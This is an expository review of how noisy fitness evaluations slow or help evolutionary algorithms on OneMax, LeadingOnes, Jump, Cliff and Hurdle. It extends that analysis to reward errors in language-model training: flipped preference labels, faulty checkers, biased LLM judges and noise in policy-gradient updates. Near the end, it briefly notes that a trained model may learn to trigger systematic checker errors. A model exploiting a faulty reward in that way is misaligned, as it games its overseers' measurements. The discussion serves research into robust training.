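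Some researchers have used measurement noise in place of the random acceptance rule. *Convergence rate of a simulated annealing algorithm with noisy observations* (2017) describes a proposal to accept a move whenever its noisy score is better. *Stochastic Annealing* shows that this approximates the behaviour of a system at a fixed temperature, and that a corrected rule can reproduce that behaviour exactly if the distribution of the errors is known. *Characterisation of the probabilistic travelling salesman problem* applies the uncorrected rule to a route-planning problem and averages several measurements before each comparison. Averaging more measurements reduces the error, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

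Deliberate acceptance can still do worse than accidental errors if the rule does not suit the landscape. On Hurdle with width 14, no fixed temperature works well for the Metropolis algorithm, because the drop from a peak into the valley is 13 times as large as a single step on the slope. If the algorithm accepts a one-step loss with probability q, it accepts the drop with probability q¹³. At q = 0.6, it accepts the drop about once in 770 attempts, but false steps on the slope outnumber correct ones once fewer than 38 zeros remain. At q = 0.1, the search can climb to about 9 zeros, but it accepts the drop only once in 10 trillion attempts.

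One-bit prior noise avoids this problem because it makes a false acceptance about equally likely for large and small losses. A rule that accepted each worse neighbour with probability 1/600 would work about as well.

### The Metropolis algorithm on Cliff

The same difficulty appears on Cliff, even though this landscape looks ideal for the Metropolis algorithm because the search has to accept only one bad step. Fitness rises with the number of 1s until m zeros remain, drops by d at the next 1, and then rises again to the optimum. Doerr, El Ghazi El Houssaini and colleagues (2023) proved in *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* that on most Cliff functions the Metropolis algorithm is slower than the (1+1) EA, even with the best possible temperature.

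The temperature has to be low because the search must also climb. On OneMax, the Metropolis algorithm takes polynomial time only if it accepts a loss of 1 with a probability of at most order (log n)/n. Doerr and colleagues found that if this probability is c·ln n/n, the time is about n^(c+1)/(c·ln n). Doubling the probability from ln n/n to 2 ln n/n therefore multiplies the time by about n/2.

A low temperature makes the search very unlikely to accept the drop of d, since the probability of doing so is the probability of accepting a one-point loss, raised to the power d. Even after accepting the drop, the search usually returns straight to the local optimum, because most flips at that point turn a 1 into a 0. The (1+1) EA instead jumps over the drop by flipping several 0s at once.

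With 100 bits, the drop at 20 zeros and d = 3, the (1+1) EA must flip four of the 20 zeros and nothing else, which it can do in 4,845 ways. A rough calculation gives about 60,000 steps for the (1+1) EA and about 100,000 for the Metropolis algorithm at its best temperature. The difference is modest, but accepting worse solutions brings no gain even on a landscape where the Metropolis algorithm needs to accept only one.

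The Metropolis algorithm does better on some other landscapes. Doerr and colleagues cite a result showing that it is faster than elitist evolutionary algorithms by a factor of about n on DLB, a function with many local optima but always a better solution two flips away. They also cite an artificial function on which simulated annealing takes polynomial time but the Metropolis algorithm is inefficient at every fixed temperature. The Metropolis algorithm takes exponential time on Jump, but it often succeeds in practice, so Doerr and colleagues conclude that theory does not yet fully explain why it works.

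### Discarding the parent: comma selection on Jump

Comma selection also lets an algorithm give up its best solution, because it discards all parents at every step. The algorithm creates λ offspring from μ parents and makes the μ best offspring the next parents. With plus selection, the old parents compete with the offspring, so the algorithm never loses its best solution. Many researchers had hoped that comma selection would help a search leave local optima.

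Doerr compared the two methods on Jump. With plus selection, the search has to cross the gap in a single mutation, which flips the k remaining 0s and nothing else. The probability of this is

pₖ = (1 − 1/n)^(n−k) · n^(−k),

so the search takes about 1/pₖ evaluations. For 100 bits and a gap of 4, this is about 260 million.

Doerr proved that comma selection takes at least as long on Jump as plus selection, apart from terms that become negligible as n grows. The result holds for gaps up to n/10 if λ is at least 2μ, at least of order log n, and not exponentially large. For smaller ratios of λ to μ, earlier work by Lehre shows that selection is too weak, and the search takes exponential time on any function that does not have an enormous number of optima. Jump therefore has no intermediate ratio at which the search gives up its best solution often enough to escape but not so often that it stops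 making progress.

The reason is that strings in the gap are fitter the closer they are to the local optimum, so selection returns the search there. If the parents include a string inside the gap, fewer than half of its offspring stay at least as far into the gap, and the rest are fitter. An offspring that deep can become the best of the next generation only if more than λ − μ offspring, and so at least half, are at least as deep. This is very unlikely when λ is large. Doerr gives a population a value of about n^L if its deepest member is L steps into the gap, and shows that this value rises by at most 1 per generation on average. The value must reach about 1/(λpₖ) before the search finds the optimum, which gives the lower bound.

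Doerr does not advise against comma selection in general. On a Cliff function whose drop lies n/3 steps from the optimum, comma selection with a single parent has a polynomial runtime bound of order n²⁵, while plus selection almost always needs at least n^(n/4) evaluations. Lengler, Schiller and Sieberling found that comma selection also has an advantage on landscapes with randomly planted false optima. But Doerr argues that the difficulty on Jump is probably typical of local optima that attract the search from several steps away.

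The same pull stops one-bit prior noise from helping. Suppose RLS is at a local optimum of Jump with n = 100 bits and a gap of 4, and the noise rate is p = 1/600, as in the Hurdle example. RLS needs an error for each of its first three steps across the valley, because correct scores lead it back almost immediately. The fourth step reaches the optimum and needs no error. The average wait is therefore about n⁴/(24p³), or 9 × 10¹⁴ steps, compared with about 44,000 for the whole search on Hurdle.

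## How noise slows a search, and what the remedies cost

On Hurdle, errors help because correct comparisons keep RLS stuck. If correct comparisons already lead to the best solution, a wrong one usually undoes progress. The slowdown depends on how much progress a single mistake can undo.

### The threshold on OneMax

Mistakes matter most near the optimum, where most flips turn a 1 into a 0. As on the slopes of Hurdle, steps away from the optimum become as common as steps towards it once the search is close enough. For RLS on 100-bit OneMax with one-bit prior noise at p = 5 per cent, this happens when about five zeros remain, and the search gets any closer only by chance.

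Droste proved that the (1+1) EA takes polynomial time on OneMax if p is at most of order (log n)/n. If p grows faster than that, the time is superpolynomial. The chance that a run finishes in polynomial time is then superpolynomially small, so the slowdown is not due to a few very slow runs.

A calculation for RLS shows where the logarithm comes from. For small p, turning the last 0 into a 1 takes about ((1 + p)ⁿ − 1)/p steps on average, including the time lost to false steps. The factor (1 + p)ⁿ is close to e^(pn), which equals nᶜ when p = c·ln n/n. This is polynomial in n if c is fixed, but superpolynomial if c grows with n.

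For n = 100, (ln n)/n is 4.6 per cent. This is not a safety limit, because the theorem omits constants and would read the same if the figure were three times as large. It describes how the tolerable noise rate shrinks as strings get longer. At a fixed length, the time rises steeply but without a sudden break. The same calculation, applied to a whole search that starts with 50 zeros, gives roughly these times:

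| Noise rate | Steps for RLS on 100-bit OneMax |
|---|---|
| 0 | 450 |
| 1% | 570 |
| 5% | 3,400 |
| 10% | 80,000 |
| 20% | over 25 million |

### Losing a long prefix on LeadingOnes

When RLS mistakenly accepts a worse solution, it loses one point of fitness on OneMax but can lose most of its fitness on LeadingOnes. LeadingOnes counts the 1s before the first 0, so 11011 scores 2 and 11101 scores 3. It models problems in which decisions have to be right in sequence. Without noise, the (1+1) EA takes about 0.86n² steps on it, or 8,600 for 100 bits.

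Suppose the parent has 80 leading 1s and a mutation flips bit 20. The offspring has only 19 leading 1s, so a correct comparison would reject it. But if noise flips bit 10 in the copy of the parent used for evaluation, the parent scores 9 and the search accepts the offspring, which scores 19.

Flipping bit 20 back takes about 120 steps on average. In the meantime, bits 21 to 80 have no effect on the fitness, so the search accepts random changes to them. After ten accepted mutations, the chance that all 60 are still unflipped is about 1 in 400. By the time the search repairs bit 20, it has to rebuild most of those 60 bits.

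Sudholt proved that the expected optimisation time of the (1+1) EA on LeadingOnes is

Θ(n²) · exp(Θ(min{pn², n}))

for one-bit noise at any rate p up to 1/2, where exp(x) means eˣ. The factor n² is the time without noise. The exponential factor reflects how often the search has to start again. Once it has more than two thirds of the bits in place, each step has a chance of order p of causing a lasting setback. The climb takes about n² steps, so the chance of completing it without a setback is roughly e^(−pn²), up to a constant in the exponent. The average number of attempts is the inverse of that chance.

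The cap at n applies when the noise is strong. At noise rates up to 1/2, a move from a worse string to a better one is at least as likely as the reverse. In the long run, the search therefore visits the optimum at least as often as any other string, which limits the time to 2^O(n).

The running time is polynomial only if pn² is at most of order log n, so the threshold is (log n)/n². Qian, Bian and colleagues (2017), in *Running Time Analysis of the (1+1)-EA for OneMax and LeadingOnes*, had already proved that the time is polynomial for noise rates up to this order, but they proved it superpolynomial only for rates above (log n)/n. Their experiments suggested that the true threshold was (log n)/n², and Sudholt's theorem confirmed it.

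For n = 100, (ln n)/n² is about 1 in 2,200, a hundredth of the figure for OneMax. The omitted constants matter here too. In Sudholt's experiments with 100 bits, the average time rose sharply at a noise rate of around 1 in 256, about eight times the formula's value. At 1 in 64, nearly every run failed to find the optimum within the limit of 100,000 steps.

### Averaging several evaluations

The most direct remedy is to evaluate each solution m times and compare the averages, which multiplies the evaluations per step by m. Qian and colleagues proved that with a suitable m, the (1+1) EA takes polynomial time on both OneMax and LeadingOnes at every rate of one-bit noise.

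For normally distributed posterior noise, averaging can require only a modest number of extra evaluations. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova, 2024) cites a proof that the (1+1) EA keeps its noise-free speed on OneMax, up to a constant factor, if the noise variance is at most 1/(4 log n), which is about 0.054 for 100 bits. Averaging m readings divides the variance by m, so 19 readings are enough to bring a variance of 1 below the limit. Each step then takes 38 evaluations instead of 2.

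Averaging works only if the better of two solutions also has the higher average score. Heavy bitwise noise can break this condition. If the noise flips each bit with a probability above 1/2, OneMax strings with more 1s get lower scores on average, so averaging more readings makes the search more likely to choose the worse string.

Averaging can also fail in one small part of a landscape. *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (Qian, Bian and colleagues, 2018) studies LeadingOnes with one-bit noise at p = 1, where every evaluation scores the string with one bit flipped. Without averaging, the (1+1) EA takes exponential time. Averaging 4n⁴ log n/15 readings per score reduces this to polynomial time, but with n⁵ or more readings the time is exponential again.

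This happens because the optimum no longer has the highest average score. With 100 bits, the noise always flips a bit in the string of all 1s, so that string averages 49.5. A string whose only 0 is the last bit averages 49.51, because once in 100 evaluations the noise flips that bit to 1 and the string scores 100. A moderate sample is too small to detect a difference of 0.01 reliably, but large enough for most other comparisons. With n⁵ readings the search detects the difference, and once it holds a string that ranks above the optimum, it almost never leaves that string.

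This failure needs extreme noise, since the same averages show that for 100 bits the optimum ranks first at every noise rate below about 99 per cent. The proof also guarantees only that about one run in n gets trapped, which is enough to make the average time exponential. The theorem's sample size is a more practical objection. For 100 bits, 4n⁴ log n/15 is more than 100 million readings per score, although far fewer may be enough.

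Some refinements need fewer evaluations. Antipov and colleagues cite a result that comparing medians instead of means can reduce the sample size to order log n if the noise is not too strong. Adaptive sampling starts with a few evaluations and adds more only until the difference between two solutions is clear. Qian and colleagues constructed a noisy version of OneMax on which adaptive sampling works, but using populations or averaging a fixed number of evaluations fails.

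### Populations as filters

A search can also guard against errors by evaluating more solutions instead of re-evaluating the same ones. The (1+λ) EA creates λ offspring from one parent, picks the one with the highest score and compares it with the parent. About 37 per cent of the offspring are copies of the parent, because mutation flips none of their bits. The search would lose its current fitness by underrating the parent only if it also underrated every copy.

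Sudholt's analysis of this algorithm on LeadingOnes requires λ to be at least 3.42 log n, with the logarithm to base 2, which is 23 offspring for 100 bits. Even if half of all scores are wrong, the chance that the noise affects the parent and all its copies is then about 1 in 200 per step. The expected number of evaluations is

O(n² · e^(O(pn/λ))).

The exponent is smaller than for the (1+1) EA by a factor of order λn, which guarantees polynomial time for noise rates up to order λ(log n)/n, compared with (log n)/n² for a single offspring. In the experiments with 100 bits, eight offspring were enough at a noise rate of 1/4 and sixteen at 1/2, while the (1+1) EA had already failed at 1/64. Time in these experiments was measured in steps, and with re-evaluation a step with sixteen offspring takes 17 evaluations, compared with 2 for the (1+1) EA.

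On OneMax, protection against noise requires even fewer extra evaluations. Antipov and colleagues proved that with a population of order log n, the (1+λ) EA can tolerate bitwise noise that affects a constant share of all evaluations and still finish in O(n log n) evaluations, as the (1+1) EA does without noise. An earlier proof, for one-bit noise, required more than n offspring per step and gave a bound of at least order n³ log n.

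Their proof estimates how much of an apparent improvement is real. The search has only the offspring's score, measured after noise has altered its string. Wherever the altered string differs from the parent, either the mutation or the noise flipped the bit. If each flips one bit on average, the two causes are about equally likely, so roughly half of the apparent progress is real. The population makes apparent progress very likely at each step, and it is enough for a constant fraction of that progress to be real.

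The (μ+1) EA instead keeps μ parents, adds one offspring and discards whichever solution scores worst, so a good solution is lost only if it appears worse than all the others. Qian and colleagues demonstrate this protection with an artificial kind of noise that returns 2n minus the true OneMax score half the time. Every string's average score is then exactly n, so averaging repeated evaluations does not help. With 3 log n parents, about 20 for 100 bits, the algorithm still solves the problem in O(n log³ n) evaluations, because the best string is discarded only if the noise inflates the scores of all the others at once. With a constant number of parents, it takes exponential time.

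Antipov and colleagues doubt that results for such an artificial noise model extend to more common ones. Under very strong normally distributed noise, the ranking reverses, and parent populations need superpolynomial time on OneMax while averaging succeeds. Using a parent population also takes μ + 1 evaluations per step when all μ parents are re-evaluated.

### Keeping old scores

All these methods add evaluations, but Antipov and Doerr proved that on LeadingOnes the (1+1) EA can tolerate more noise with fewer. If it keeps the parent's first score instead of re-evaluating the parent, it still finds the optimum in O(n²) steps when noise affects a constant share of evaluations. With re-evaluation, the noise rate it can tolerate falls towards zero as n grows, at the rate (log n)/n².

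If the search stores a parent's score, it cannot later underrate a parent it scored correctly. It can still accept a bad offspring that the evaluator overrates, but the stored score makes that mistake easier to repair.

Suppose the parent is 11100 with a correct score of 3. A mutation flips the second bit, giving 10100, and the noise flips the same bit back before scoring. The offspring gets a 3 and replaces the parent, although its true fitness is 1. If the search re-evaluated this new parent, the next correct score would be 1, and the search would then accept changes to the third bit freely. With the stored 3, a correctly scored offspring must start with three 1s to be accepted. The search therefore stays at 10100, with the third bit fixed, until a mutation restores the second bit.

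The simplest version of the proof covers one-bit noise at rate q and mutations that flip exactly one bit, as in RLS. It tracks whether the stored score is correct, too high or too low:

- From a correct score, the chance of moving to a score that is too high is at most q/n per step, because the noise has to hide one particular faulty bit.
- The chance of moving to a score that is too low is also at most q/n. The mutation has to flip the first 0, and the noise has to spoil the score of the improved string.
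- From either wrong state, the chance of returning to a correct score is at least (1 − q)/n per step, since one suitable mutation with a correct evaluation is enough.

A wrong score therefore lasts at most n/(1 − q) steps on average, and one arises at most about once in n/(2q) steps. Together these bounds mean that the search returns to a correct score every (1 + q)/(1 − q) steps or sooner on average. Each time it holds one, it has a chance of at least (1 − q)/n of a correctly scored improvement, and it needs at most n improvements. The total is at most

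(1 + q)n²/(1 − q)²

steps, plus a small term for the start. For 100 bits this is about 13,600 steps at q = 0.1 and 60,000 at q = 0.5. The same argument gives 10,000 without noise, about twice the true value.

For bitwise noise, the theorem requires the noise to flip fewer bits than the mutation does, so that repairing an error is more likely than making it worse. It covers rates up to about 0.39 flipped bits per evaluation, but the method also worked at higher rates in experiments. At an average of one flipped bit per evaluation and lengths of up to 512 bits, all runs but one found the optimum within 100n² steps. The remaining run had stored a score that hid three 0s, and it needed 1.4 times the limit. With re-evaluation, the best string at 512 bits averaged less than a tenth of the maximum fitness.

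Antipov and Doerr expect similar results on other problems, but there is evidence that storing scores can do harm. They cite an algorithm modelled on ant colonies that essentially cannot find shortest paths under random delays unless it re-evaluates its solutions. On LeadingOnes, a string whose true score matches the stored one is usually one bit flip away. But if noise inflates a stored score far above the true score of any nearby solution, the search may have to wait for another score to be inflated as much.

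*Runtime Analysis of the (μ+1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (Lengler and Ravi, 2026) reports signs that larger populations help under noise, in a model where every solution keeps its first score. Each offspring's true fitness is its parent's plus a normally distributed change that is usually negative. Without noise, extra parents only slow the search, and ten parents progress at about 29 per cent of the speed of one. In simulations with normally distributed errors in the scores, the best number of parents was greater than one and increased with the noise. At the highest noise level, small populations were several orders of magnitude slower than without noise. A likely reason is that a single parent with a lucky score blocks every ordinary offspring, while a larger population accepts any offspring that beats its worst member. Lengler and Ravi prove results only for the noise-free case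 and leave open whether the advantage of larger populations lasts in the long run.

Lucky scores also affected the evolutionary search in *Feedback Over Form* (2026), which looked for good ways to combine small language models that write code. The search scored each combination once, on 25 problems, so one lucky solution raised the score by four percentage points. When the researchers repeated the evaluation five times, the averages were 5 to 7 per cent lower than the original scores. The combination with the best average did not come from the search run with the highest original score. The paper recommends averaging three to five evaluations or removing the randomness from the models' outputs.

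### What the remedies do on Hurdle

On the 100-bit Hurdle landscape with width 14, Sudholt also tested a version of RLS that creates several offspring per step, each with one flipped bit. With eight offspring, almost every run failed to find the optimum within a million steps at noise rates from 1/1,024 to 1/16, where a single offspring had worked well. With sixteen, only one run succeeded across all noise rates, taking 795,151 steps at a noise rate of 1/2.

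At the last peak, which has 14 zeros, producing eight offspring gives the search more chances to accept a string with 13 zeros by mistake, and at p = 1/16 this happens about once in ten steps. But from 13 zeros, each new offspring has an 87 per cent chance of being back on the peak. The search moves on only if all eight either miss the peak or get a wrong score, which has a probability of about 1 in 750,000. By this calculation, crossing the last valley would take more than seven million steps.

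The population therefore corrects the useful mistake almost immediately. The same reliability protects a long prefix of ones on LeadingOnes. Higher noise rates can partly offset the effect, and in Sudholt's experiments larger populations raised the range of useful noise rates.

Averaging many readings or storing the parent's score would also, in practice, keep RLS from crossing the valley. Both make the search accept fewer worse neighbours or reverse such moves, which are harmful on a slope but necessary for leaving a local optimum. At any one stage, removing the effect of noise also removes any benefit from it. A search could allow errors early and average more readings later, as simulated annealing lowers its temperature, but someone would have to decide when to switch.

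## Errors that never change: why a fixed reward model adds false peaks

Most of the results so far assume that the evaluator draws a new error every time it scores a string. *From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Parameter-less Compact Genetic Algorithm* (2020) justifies this convention on the grounds that it prevents a single exceptional error from misleading the search for the rest of the run. A fixed error can mislead the search for that long because it recurs every time the same string is scored.

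Suppose the string 1011 has a true OneMax fitness of 3 and a fixed error of +1.6, so it always scores 4.6. Its neighbour 1111 has a true fitness of 4 and an error of +0.3, so it scores 4.3. The other three neighbours score less than 4. RLS will reject all four and stay at 1011 forever. The fixed errors have created a local optimum that OneMax does not have. Averaging repeated evaluations does not remove it, because each string gets the same score every time.

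### How many false peaks there are

Friedrich and colleagues use the name rugged OneMax for a landscape on which every string has its own independent fixed error. Population geneticists study the same landscape as the Rough Mount Fuji model, and Neidhart, Szendro and Krug (2014), in *Adaptation in tunably rugged fitness landscapes*, calculated how many local optima it has. If there were only errors and no slope, a string and its n neighbours would be equally likely to have the highest score, so each string would be a local optimum with probability 1/(n + 1). With a slope that adds c for each extra 1, and errors from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail), a string with z zeros is a local optimum with probability

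1/(1 + z·eᶜ + (n − z)·e⁻ᶜ).

With 100 bits and c = 1, as on OneMax, the errors have a standard deviation of about 1.3. A string with 50 zeros has a 1 in 155 chance of being a local optimum, and one with 10 zeros has a 1 in 61 chance, because fewer of its neighbours have an extra 1. The whole landscape has about 8 × 10²⁷ local optima, whereas OneMax has one. The string with the highest score has 27 zeros on average, so even a search that found it would end well short of the string of all 1s.

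The number of false peaks also depends on how large the rarest errors can be. If all errors lie within a range narrower than one step of the slope, there are no false peaks. If very large errors are more common than under an exponential distribution, the slope has almost no effect on the number of peaks in long strings.

### Why hill climbers stop early

Friedrich and colleagues proved that RLS makes hardly any progress on rugged OneMax. In their clearest result, each error has a geometric distribution, like the number of fair-coin tosses up to the first head. With high probability, RLS then makes at most log² n improvements before it stops for good, although it needs about n/2 more 1s to reach the top.

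RLS stops because it selects for lucky errors. A neighbour with an extra 1 scores higher than the current string unless its error is at least one point smaller. With coin-toss errors, a better neighbour's error is on average at least one point larger than the current string's. At least half of the average gain in score therefore comes from luck, and the larger the error becomes, the harder it is to beat. A 100-bit string with 50 zeros and an error of 12 has about a 3 per cent chance of having a better neighbour.

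The (1+1) EA can jump further, but the same thing happens to it if the errors are somewhat larger. The result for RLS is weaker when the errors are normally distributed. If the variance is at least about 12 for 100 bits, the chance that RLS never reaches a string with more than three quarters 1s doesn't vanish as the number of bits grows.

A steep enough slope can prevent this. *Phase transition in random adaptive walks on correlated fitness landscapes* (Park, Szendro and colleagues, 2014) studies uphill walks on the same kind of landscape, with exponentially distributed errors. The number of steps in a walk grows as the logarithm of the string length on a gentle slope, but in proportion to the length on a steep one. Small fixed errors may therefore do little harm.

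In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, the errors had a variance of 5 and the strings had between 100 and 1,000 bits. After n² steps, neither RLS nor the (1+1) EA had found a string with more than 60 per cent 1s, and drawing strings at random did better than either algorithm. The longer the strings, the closer the share of 1s was to the starting 50 per cent.

### A search that keeps probabilities instead of a solution

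The compact genetic algorithm (cGA) reached the string of all 1s in all of those experiments. *Efficient Noisy Optimisation with the Sliding Window Compact Genetic Algorithm* (Lucas, Liu and Pérez-Liébana, 2017) describes it as a search that replaces the population with a probability distribution over bit strings. For each bit, the cGA stores the probability that the bit is a 1, starting at 1/2. At each step it draws two strings from these probabilities and compares their scores once. Wherever the two strings differ, it moves the stored probability by 1/K towards the winner's bit, where K is a number the user chooses.

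Suppose K = 20 and the first two strings are 1011, which scores 4.6, and 0110, which scores 2.1. The four probabilities change from 0.5 to 0.55, 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The second probability moves the wrong way because the winner happened to have a 0 there, but the step is small and comparisons between other strings will tend to correct it.

The cGA copes with fixed errors because it almost never draws the same string twice until it is close to the string of all 1s. At the start, two 100-bit draws are identical with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Even when each bit's probability of being 1 has risen to 0.9, two draws match only about once in 400 million pairs. Whether a string's error is fixed matters only if the string is drawn again, so the fixed errors act like fresh ones and average out over many different strings.

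The errors also add little to the randomness already in the cGA's comparisons. Without errors, if the first two 100-bit strings differ in a particular bit, the one with the 1 wins about 55.7 per cent of the time, because the other 99 bits usually decide the comparison. Normally distributed errors with a variance of 5 lower this only to about 55.2 per cent.

Friedrich and colleagues proved that, for normal errors of any variance σ², the cGA reaches any fixed share of 1s below 100 per cent in O(K√n·σ²) iterations. K must be larger than order σ²√n·log n, so larger errors require smaller steps and more time, but the time remains polynomial in n and σ². The cGA succeeds by following the slope and missing the false peaks. They did not prove that it finds the string with the highest score, which ranks first partly because of a lucky error.

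### Planted optima and the height of the peaks

Even rare false peaks can do serious harm. In *Comma Selection Outperforms Plus Selection on OneMax with Randomly Planted Optima*, Jorritsma, Lengler and Sudholt (2025) gave each string a small probability p of receiving a fixed bonus d on top of its OneMax score. They compared plus and comma selection, with one parent and λ offspring, by the time each took to reach a score slightly below n.

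For suitable values of λ and p, comma selection takes Θ(n log n) evaluations and plus selection takes Θ((n log n)/p). Once plus selection finds a string with the bonus, it will in practice accept only other strings with the bonus, which make up a share p of all strings. But these strings form a OneMax landscape d points higher, so the search can still climb. For most reasonable settings, comma selection is faster by at most a factor of order n log n.

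Lengler and colleagues showed that the difference becomes far greater if the bonuses vary in size, because plus selection then keeps exchanging one false peak for a higher one. Suppose a 150-bit string has 10 zeros and a large bonus, and bonuses follow an exponential distribution with mean 2.5. To be accepted, a neighbour that loses a 1 needs a bonus at least one point higher than the current string's, while a neighbour that gains a 1 can have a bonus one point lower. A bonus is about 2.2 times as likely to meet the lower minimum, but 140 of the 150 neighbours lose a 1. If the next accepted string is a neighbour with a bonus, it is therefore about six times as likely to have lost a 1 as to have gained one.

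They proved that the time plus selection takes depends on how quickly bonuses become rarer as they get larger. The table shows this for three distributions, assuming that 2.45 per cent of strings have a bonus, as in one of their experiments. For the Pareto distribution, which has a heavy upper tail, a bonus is at least d with probability 1/d².

| Bonus of at least | Exponential, mean 2.5 | Pareto | Uniform, 0 to 4 |
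|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 90 strings | 1 in 160 | 1 in 80 |
| 10 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 4,100 | none |
| 20 | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 16,000 | none |
| 40 | 1 in 360 million | 1 in 65,000 | none |

When bonuses are exponentially distributed, slightly higher ones are common enough for the search to climb to a very high one, which is then almost impossible to beat. Plus selection then takes time exponential in some power of n. With normally distributed bonuses, the time is still superpolynomial. For the Pareto distribution, the proof gives only a polynomial lower bound, because even very high bonuses are not extremely rare. In the experiments, uniform bonuses caused a smaller slowdown, because the search soon reaches the maximum bonus.

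In one run with 150 bits, eight offspring and exponential bonuses, comma selection reached its target in under 400 generations, while plus selection had not reached it after a billion and had accepted no new strings in the last 975 million.

Comma selection escapes a planted peak when none of the offspring is a copy of the parent. With eight offspring this happens about once in 39 generations, and the search then usually loses the peak's bonus, however large it was. A planted peak is a single string on an ordinary slope, so the strings around it do not lead the search back, unlike those around a local optimum on Jump. The proof for comma selection requires the planted peaks to be sparse.

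Fresh errors could free RLS from a planted peak in much the same way. Suppose RLS is at a planted peak with 14 zeros in a 100-bit string, none of the neighbours has a bonus, and one-bit prior noise occurs at a rate of 1/600, as in the Hurdle example. The fixed errors make this peak a local optimum, so RLS can leave it only with the help of fresh errors. When the noise affects the parent, the evaluator returns a neighbour's score, which doesn't include the bonus, however large it is. By a rough calculation, RLS escapes about once in 700 steps, and after more than nine in ten escapes the next improvement leads to a string other than the peak.

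### Which reward errors are fixed

Language-model training can involve both random and fixed errors, and a random error may become fixed before the policy receives any reward.

Mistakes in preference labels become fixed errors in the trained reward model. Suppose ten annotators compare answers A and B. Seven prefer A, but two of them press the wrong button, so the record shows five votes for each. A reward model that fits these labels exactly gives A and B the same reward, instead of a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Collecting more labels before training would reduce the error, but scoring the answers again afterwards would not. A flipped label also persists in DPO, which trains directly on the recorded labels and reuses them on every pass through the data.

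If a deterministic reward model or checking program scores an answer wrongly, it makes the same error every time it scores that answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, mentions a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more. If the reference is 12,345, this checker will always accept 12,346.

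A language model used as a judge can have both random error and bias. At temperature zero it always gives its most probable verdict, but at a higher temperature it samples the verdict and may give different verdicts on the same output. Suppose it accepts a particular wrong answer 70 per cent of the time. Each verdict is either 0 or 1, and the average approaches 0.7, although the true reward is 0. Averaging 25 verdicts reduces the typical random error from 0.46 to 0.09 but leaves the bias of 0.7 unchanged.

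Using several judges may not remove the bias either, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges count as only about two independent votes. Averaging nine independent judges would reduce the typical error by a factor of three, but averaging two would reduce it by a factor of only 1.4.

If the answer key is wrong, all attempts at that question share the error. Suppose the correct answer is 42 but the key gives 24. In a group of eight outputs, five answer 42, one answers 24 and two give other wrong answers. Only the output with 24 gets a reward of 1, so under GRPO its advantage is about +2.65, while the five correct outputs get −0.38 each. Sampling more attempts does not correct the error, which recurs whenever the question comes up again. Gupta and Joshi report that 11 per cent of the reference solutions in HumanEval,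 a set of programming problems, are wrong.

### Errors with a pattern

A policy is a probability distribution, like the one the cGA stores, and it seldom produces the same long output twice. If the reward errors on different outputs were as unrelated as those on rugged OneMax, they would largely act like fresh errors even if each one were fixed. This argument is weaker for short outputs, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer, because they recur often.

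A real reward model's errors on different outputs are often related. Liu and colleagues describe a reward model that computes a weighted sum of features of the prompt and output. If mistaken labels make one weight too high, every output with that feature gets too high a score, including outputs that no annotator has seen.

The cGA has no protection against an error of this kind. Suppose every string that starts with 0 gets a fixed bonus of 3. Such a string scores two points more than the same string with its first bit changed to 1, so the cGA will learn to start with 0, even if it never draws any string twice. Averaging over different strings does not help, because all those that start with 0 have the same error.

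Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction for automatic checkers in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They call an error random if, for a given true reward, it does not depend on the question or the output, and systematic if it does. Random errors occur at a constant rate during training, but the rate of systematic errors can change because the model may learn to trigger or avoid them.

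Sudholt's result on Hurdle requires an error that affects one comparison and is probably gone by the next. A deterministic reward model, a model fitted to flipped labels or a wrong answer key cannot supply such errors, because its errors are a fixed part of the landscape the search climbs. The random part of a sampled judge's verdict or a program test that occasionally times out could supply them. But these errors could free a search only from local optima of the average score, which still includes the judge's bias. The search would also have to act on single comparisons, as RLS does.

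## What fresh reward noise does to a policy-gradient update

RLS uses two noisy scores to decide whether to move or stay, whereas a policy-gradient method changes the probability of each sampled output in proportion to its reward. Random errors with an average of zero therefore cancel out in the average update. They still make individual updates more erratic, but this effect is smallest when the policy almost always produces the same output.

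### The average update stays the same

The simplest policy, called a softmax policy, gives each possible output i its own parameter θᵢ and makes its probability πᵢ proportional to e^θᵢ. After the policy produces output y and receives reward R, the plain policy gradient changes the parameters by

η(R − b)(e_y − π).

Here η is the step size, b is the baseline, π is the list of all probabilities, and e_y is a list with a 1 for output y and a 0 for every other output. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) derives the gradient of the log-probability of y as e_y − π. If three outputs have probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, this gradient is (0.1, −0.09, −0.01) for the first output and (−0.9, −0.09, 0.99) for the third.

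Suppose the evaluator adds an error ε to the reward, with mean zero and variance σ², drawn independently of the output. The update then gains an extra term, ηε(e_y − π). Because ε is independent of y, the average of this term is the average of ε times the average of η(e_y − π), which is zero. The extra term is also uncorrelated with the clean update, so the two variances add up. Its covariance matrix is η²σ²F, where

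F = diag(π) − ππᵀ,

and diag(π) is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the output distribution responds to small changes in the parameters. Averaging the update over N sampled outputs divides the added variance by N.

The same argument holds for a language model, in which each parameter affects many outputs. The gradient of the log-probability replaces e_y − π, and F becomes the average of the product of that gradient and its transpose. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for training targets, where adding noise leaves a model's average output unchanged after one step but increases its variance.

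### Why the noise is weakest where the policy is stuck

A simple example is a policy with two outputs and a single parameter z, which sets the probability of the better output to s = 1/(1 + e^−z). In one step, reward errors typically move z by ησ√(s(1 − s)) and s by ησ(s(1 − s))^1.5. When s is 50 per cent, it typically moves by 0.125ησ. The movement is about 130 times smaller when s is 1 per cent, and about 4,000 times smaller when s is 0.1 per cent.

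When a policy nearly always produces the worse output, nearly all the reward errors fall on that output. These errors barely change the policy, because the output's probability is already close to 1 and can hardly rise. An error on the better output would change the policy much more, but the policy rarely samples that output.

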